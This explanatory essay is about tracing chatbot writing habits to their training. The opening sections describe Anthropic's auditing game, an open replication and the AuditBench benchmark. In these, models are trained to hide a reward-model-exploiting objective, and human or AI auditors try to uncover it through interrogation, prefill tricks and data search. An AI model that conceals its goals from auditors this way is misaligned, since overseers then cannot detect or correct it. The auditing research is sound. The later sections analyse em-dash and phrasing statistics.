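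Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its strange habits. The team found a feature that became active when the model suddenly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. After more searching, they gave the model a list of the habits they had found, and the feature for reward-model biases was the eighth most active.

Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. The team made the model begin its answers with words such as "I should remember not to mention", as if it were writing private notes, and sampled hundreds of answers. Some of them mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, but found what it was looking for slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's name that it had noticed in a training example.

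Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biased habits and never found the cause. It came close at times, such as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. But without the data, the team couldn't rule out that Anthropic had directly trained the model to have each habit. The other teams could check this in the examples they received, which contained no stanzas about the poem itself.

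The most informative comparison is between Teams 3 and 4. Team 3 had the model's weights but only sent it prompts, as Team 4 did, so its main advantage was the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic and had one day instead of two for the second part of the task. The game also had only four teams, and they differed in size and experience.

### The replication and a larger benchmark

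In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same invented documents, but replaced supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation.

Before the replica was trained to conceal its aim, it was surprisingly open about it. When a user asked why it gave probabilities as both percentages and odds, it cited biases in the reward models used to train it. After the concealment training, it said only that it found this format helpful. An automated interrogator could almost never make it confess, even when the interrogator knew the secret.

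The replication team also tried two ways of taking the model out of its usual chatbot role, with 100 samples each. In one, the model wrote the user's next message. In the other, it completed a text that described an assistant's strange behaviour and stopped just before the cause. In Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replica, both rates were nearly zero.

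The difference for the first method could easily be chance, because even at a true rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no such case about 30% of the time. For the second method, a result of zero would be extremely unlikely at a true rate of 11.4%, so it really did work less well on the replica.

When the replica was prompted to name the cause of the strange behaviour, one of its completions was that the system was optimising for user satisfaction and trying to give the most pleasing response. This explanation sounds plausible and resembles a common guess about real chatbots, but it was false in this case.

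No human teams investigated the replica, so the game itself was not repeated. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating it with their benchmark *AuditBench*, on a larger scale and with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

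The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second AI write many unfinished texts for the model to complete, so it needed no access to the weights. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well overall, and some made the agent perform worse than it had with chat alone. A stronger investigator than Haiku, a small model, might use those tools more effectively.

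The results for style are better than average. The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user through ordinary conversation, because the models displayed them openly. It had more trouble with styles that depend on the situation. One group of models gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this until it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, in which the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

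The agent could misidentify even a visible style. One behaviour was to become much more peppy as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this directly, but mistook the pattern for sycophancy.

AuditBench requires less than the original game did, since a correct guess only has to describe the behaviour. The researchers implanted behaviours using either example conversations or invented documents, and an agent that reported flattery would succeed whichever method had produced it. The benchmark improves on Team 4's result for finding behaviours, but it doesn't test whether anyone can trace them to their cause without the training data.

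### How far the game applies to ordinary chatbots

Concealment made Anthropic's game harder than an ordinary investigation, since companies aren't known to train their chatbots to hide why they use emoji. But asking a chatbot about its habits may not help much even without concealment. The replica could explain its habits because its training included documents about them, while a commercial chatbot's training usually includes nothing about the rewards used in its latest round. If a user asks why it flatters people, it will probably repeat a common theory, which may be wrong.

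The game was also easier because the teams knew that the model had a hidden defect and that its training had caused it. Users who complained about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 could not be sure of either. The documents also stated the cause explicitly. By contrast, if a thumbs-up reward makes a chatbot more flattering, its effect is spread over a very large number of scored answers, and no single document in the training data explains it.

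An investigator needs the reward scores to trace a change in style to a reward signal. OpenAI identified the Nerdy reward as the cause by comparing how its reward signals scored answers with and without goblins. Anthropic's teams couldn't have made this comparison because they received only the highest-scoring quarter of the answers from reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can sometimes do similar work on open models. Yang and colleagues could compare the SFT and preference data of Olmo 3, but they couldn't score its reinforcement learning data in the same way, because the developers had released only the prompts and rewards for that stage. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose the most during that stage.

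## What confirmed cases can say about unexplained changes of style

Developers never explain most of the changes in how their chatbots write. In one recent example, Claude Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, while its successor, Opus 5.5, used 0.8. Many readers take em dashes as a sign of AI writing. Arena posted these counts on X on 26 September 2026, four days after Anthropic released the new model, according to IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* ("AI writing traits decrease", 2026).

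Arena compared answers from August and September that both models wrote at high reasoning settings. Ten of its 12 measures of writing moved in the direction Arena considers an improvement.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

An average answer from Opus 5 contained about seven em dashes. Opus 5.5 used about two in every five answers.

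Arena's users choose their own prompts, and Opus 5.5 had been public for only a few days, so the two models probably answered somewhat different questions, but that could hardly produce a 19-fold difference. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) avoids this problem because each model wrote articles on the same 9,974 topics. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, gives its em dash rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words. The rate depends heavily on the task, since Opus 5 used em dashes five times as often on Arena as in these articles, but it fell sharply between the two models in both studies.

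### Was the em dash itself the target?

The drop in em dashes might be a by-product of Anthropic training Opus 5.5 to write shorter, plainer sentences. Arena's figures fit this quite well. At Opus 5's rates, a 481-word answer would have about 40 sentences, seven em dashes and three semicolons. Opus 5.5's answers average about 48 sentences and about one em dash or semicolon in total. That is roughly nine fewer marks and eight more sentences, as if the model now usually ends a sentence where it once used a dash or semicolon. The match could be a coincidence, since a pair of dashes around an aside can't turn into two full stops.

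The size of the fall in em dashes is harder to explain as a by-product. Semicolons also join clauses, but they fell by 73% while em dashes fell by 95%. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5.5 used em dashes far less often than the human writers, and people who write short sentences still use some. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also fell below the human rate, with 95% fewer em dashes than GPT-5. Deliberate removal is a better guess than accident, because two companies nearly eliminated the punctuation mark that readers mock most.

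An earlier change suggests that training can affect a model's use of the em dash character separately from its use of the sentence construction the dash marks. The blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a programmer who noticed that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments instead of em dashes. In one session, the programmer switched from Claude Fable, which had produced 11 em dashes in comments, to Opus 5 and changed nothing else. The model is therefore a much likelier cause than the user's instructions, unless the software sends each model a different prompt. Opus 5 still used plenty of em dashes in conversation.

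The example also shows a weakness of counting a single character. If Opus 5.5 had replaced em dashes with double hyphens, the count would have fallen just as far without any change in sentence structure. Substitution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sentences also became shorter, but counting double hyphens and colons would settle the question.

### What Anthropic has said

Oberoi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* that, according to Anthropic, users had found communication a problem with Opus 5. Oberoi also quotes an engineer at the finance company Ramp, who said Opus 5.5 followed the company's writing rules. These statements give Anthropic a motive for changing the style but don't describe a method. The comparison of the two models in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists differences in effort settings, progress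 updates and refusals, among others, but not in punctuation.

The French site menow.fr, in *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*, concluded from the announcement that the new style was not a statistical accident. That is probably right, but an aim of clearer writing doesn't show whether Anthropic targeted em dashes or how. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen he suspected developers were using "targeted evals" to remove certain habits. He called this a guess, and his study didn't examine training.

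At least three methods could have removed the em dashes:

- Anthropic could have added a penalty to the reward, so that answers with em dashes scored lower during reinforcement learning.
- It could have filtered the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, by dropping examples with em dashes or rewriting them.
- It could have put an instruction against em dashes in the system prompt.

The third method is the easiest to check. Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for Claude's website and mobile app, though not for Claude Code, as Willison (2026) notes. Anyone can search them for a rule about dashes. But such a rule couldn't explain Graphite's result if the agency sent its requests through the API, as seems likely for a study of this size. Graphite gave every model the same prompt and didn't ask any to avoid known AI habits.

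### Weighing the candidates with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally probable under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking the evidence is.

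Suppose that before seeing any data, somebody puts the odds of a penalty, filtered data and a prompt at 3 : 2 : 1. The probabilities in the following table are invented, and so is the last piece of evidence: Anthropic releases the checkpoint it saved after SFT, before any reinforcement learning, and that model already avoids em dashes.

| Evidence | Its probability under penalty, filter and prompt | Odds afterwards (penalty : filter : prompt) |
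|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| Em dashes nearly disappear from Claude's app | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| They also disappear without Anthropic's system prompt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 54 : 36 : 1 |
| The SFT checkpoint already avoids them | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 54 : 324 : 1 |

The drop in em dashes that made everyone curious does not help distinguish these three causes. The test without the system prompt reduces the probability that the prompt is the cause to about 1%, but leaves the odds of a penalty over filtered data at 3 to 2. Only the checkpoint distinguishes those two, raising the probability of filtered data from 40% to 85%.

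The public evidence about Opus 5.5 stops at the third row. Collecting another million answers would measure the drop more precisely, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two training methods, because both can produce the same drop.

### How much a confirmed case adds

A confirmed case from another model can improve the prior for an explanation of em dashes in Opus 5.5, meaning the odds somebody assigns before looking at the evidence, but it can't change the likelihood ratios. If style changes often turn out to come from rewards, a reward becomes a better first guess for the next change.

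A single confirmed case adds little evidence about which causes are common. If someone considers rewards and SFT data equally common causes, as confidently as if they had seen five cases of each, a new reward case makes the tally six to five and raises the odds in favour of a reward from 1 to 1.2. The invented checkpoint in the table changed the odds between penalty and filter by a factor of 9. Moving the prior that far would take 40 new reward cases and no new SFT cases. Even this assumes that all cases are equally relevant, although a case about flattery is probably weak evidence about punctuation.

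A case can contribute more when it reveals a cause that nobody had considered. Before OpenAI explained the goblins, hardly anyone would have listed a reward for an optional personality as a possible cause of a habit that appeared throughout ChatGPT. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of an explanation whose prior is zero. Anyone investigating a recurring word now has a reason to check whether it is concentrated in one of the chatbot's personalities.

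The disclosed cases are also a poor sample of all changes in style. Suppose that rewards and edits to SFT data cause equally many changes, but developers explain one in five of those caused by rewards and one in 50 of those caused by edits, because a reward that misfires makes a better story than a routine edit. Ten of every 11 published explanations would then involve a reward. A reader who took them as typical would put the odds that a reward caused a change in style at 10 to 1, when they are even.

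Nobody knows how often companies disclose the causes of such changes, but the confirmed cases are clearly not a random sample. OpenAI explained the flattery and the goblins after users had noticed them, and Anthropic published its findings about Claude Code after weeks of complaints. The disappearance of em dashes pleased people, so Anthropic was under little pressure to explain it. Companies also decide how much to reveal. OpenAI published measurements about the goblins, a harmless quirk, but none about the reward it suspected of contributing to the flattery, and the flattery has since featured in lawsuits.

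### Thousands of habits without an explanation

Graphite compared each model's articles with human articles on the same topics from before ChatGPT's release. It counted a word, phrase or pattern with gaps as a "tell" if the model used it at least twice as often as the human writers and it met a minimum frequency.

By this definition, Opus 5.5 has 2,548 tells, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5, 3,059 for Opus 4.6 and 3,746 for Opus 4. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins covered six creature words.

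Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that Gizmodo urged caution about Graphite's results because Graphite is a digital marketing agency. The agency has made its articles and counts available for download, so others can check them. The larger problem is interpreting the total, because the 2,548 tells are not 2,548 separate habits that each need a cause in training. Many tells overlap, since a phrase and a word within it can both count. Two collections of human articles would also differ by a factor of two on some words, especially if people had written them in different years or for different kinds of website.

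The count also gives equal weight to a phrase that Opus 5.5 uses twice as often as people do and to "this matters", which it uses 116 times as often. Graphite's other main measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the frequencies of all words and is zero when two collections use every word equally often. It fell by 19% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, from 0.064 to 0.052, while the number of tells fell by 4%. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra.

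Individual phrases changed much more than the total. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did, and Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. Anthropic could have caused the change in "can help you" by rewarding a more helpful tone, or the phrase could have come from new example answers. Nobody outside the company could plausibly investigate thousands of such changes one by one, and the company may never have noticed most of them.

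A habit may go unexplained even when users notice it. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) reports one user's count of "load-bearing", which rose from 0.5 per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav thinks one person's count is weak evidence for a 24-fold increase, but that the many complaints leave no doubt that the word became more common. Users added rules against it to their project instructions but still saw it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

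### The "not X but Y" habit

Readers also complain about sentences that reject one description to introduce another, such as "This isn't a budget, it's a promise." The device is useful when readers believe the first description, but chatbots often use it when nobody does. In instructions printed in *system prompts 2025*, one user bans it as "antithesis bloat" and asks the model to describe "what is present, not what is absent".

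In Graphite's data, Opus 5.5 used "rather than simply" 32 times as often as the human writers did, "not only about" 13 times as often, and "instead it" 8 times as often. It used the pattern "is more than a … it", where the gap can hold up to three words, 98 times as often. These figures show that the model overuses the wording, but not how often it drew a pointless contrast, because "instead it" also appears in ordinary corrections.

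TBPN Digest's *Has AI ruined the em dash?* (2025) reports that the construction appears in the same form in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That counts against a cause peculiar to one company, such as an unusual reward at Anthropic. It does much less to separate the causes that the companies could share:

- The models may have learned it from essays and advertising in their training text. A base model should then already use it often when it continues such text.
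- Raters may prefer it because it sounds insightful. A reward model trained on their choices should then give a higher score to an answer with the contrast than to a plain rewrite of the same answer.
- Developers may have trained their models on other chatbots' answers. The habit should then increase during SFT, and more so when the example answers contain more of it.

All three remain guesses, and more than one could be true. Researchers could test them on the checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo 3, although the results might not apply to Claude.

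TBPN Digest offers an explanation of the first kind for em dashes, attributing them to the professional writing in the training text, which it says uses the mark 4.4 times as often as average text. This could explain why chatbots use em dashes at all, but it doesn't easily explain why models from companies with similar sources of text use them at very different rates. AI Productivity's *Which AI Models Are Addicted to Em Dashes?* describes a test in which Mike Chambers sent five prompts to 27 models. Writer's Palmyra X5 used 21.7 em dashes per 1,000 words, about twice as many as the Claude models from version 4.5 onwards (10 to 13). The training-text explanation also doesn't account for the drop in Opus 5.5, unless Anthropic drastically changed the earlier training text too.

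### When a general guess deserves confidence

Guesses about broad causes have been right much more often than guesses about particular signals. People who suspected that users' approval had made GPT-4o flattering were largely right, according to OpenAI's account. The same explanation fits the long answers of early ChatGPT and the tone of the Llama 4 variant on Arena. Experiments such as Meta's test of heart reactions also support it, and they are better evidence than company disclosures because nobody had to infer the cause from the style.

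A general guess is also more probable because it includes many specific ones. Suppose a chatbot becomes warmer after an update, and people's approval could have caused this in five ways: thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices, Arena votes, paid raters, or an A/B test that decided which version to release. If each has a 15% chance of being the main cause, there is a 75% chance that the main cause was some form of approval, but a guess that names one of the five will probably be wrong. We can therefore reasonably be confident that approval made a chatbot warmer without knowing what the developer changed.

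Such a guess can leave much of a change unexplained. In July 2025 a user answered a question from Claude Code with "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav attributes that opening to training on human choices, citing the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. Such training plausibly explains why a model agrees too readily, but not why Claude used those three words in particular, or why complaints about them had faded by the new year. Anthropic said it had targeted sycophancy in training Sonnet 4.5, which it released that September, but Jadhav says he can't prove that the release ended Claude's use of the phrase.

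The evidence is also stronger for warmth than for length, which barely changed in Meta's experiment. The extra 28 words in Opus 5.5's answers could come from raters' preference for thorough answers, or equally from an effort to spell things out for human readers, which would fit Kernion's explanation of the earlier dense prose.

Another change in Opus 5.5 fits the approval theory poorly. According to menow.fr, Arena also found a sharp rise in words such as "perhaps" and "probably". The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised uncertainty, so a stronger reward for approval would more likely have made them rarer.
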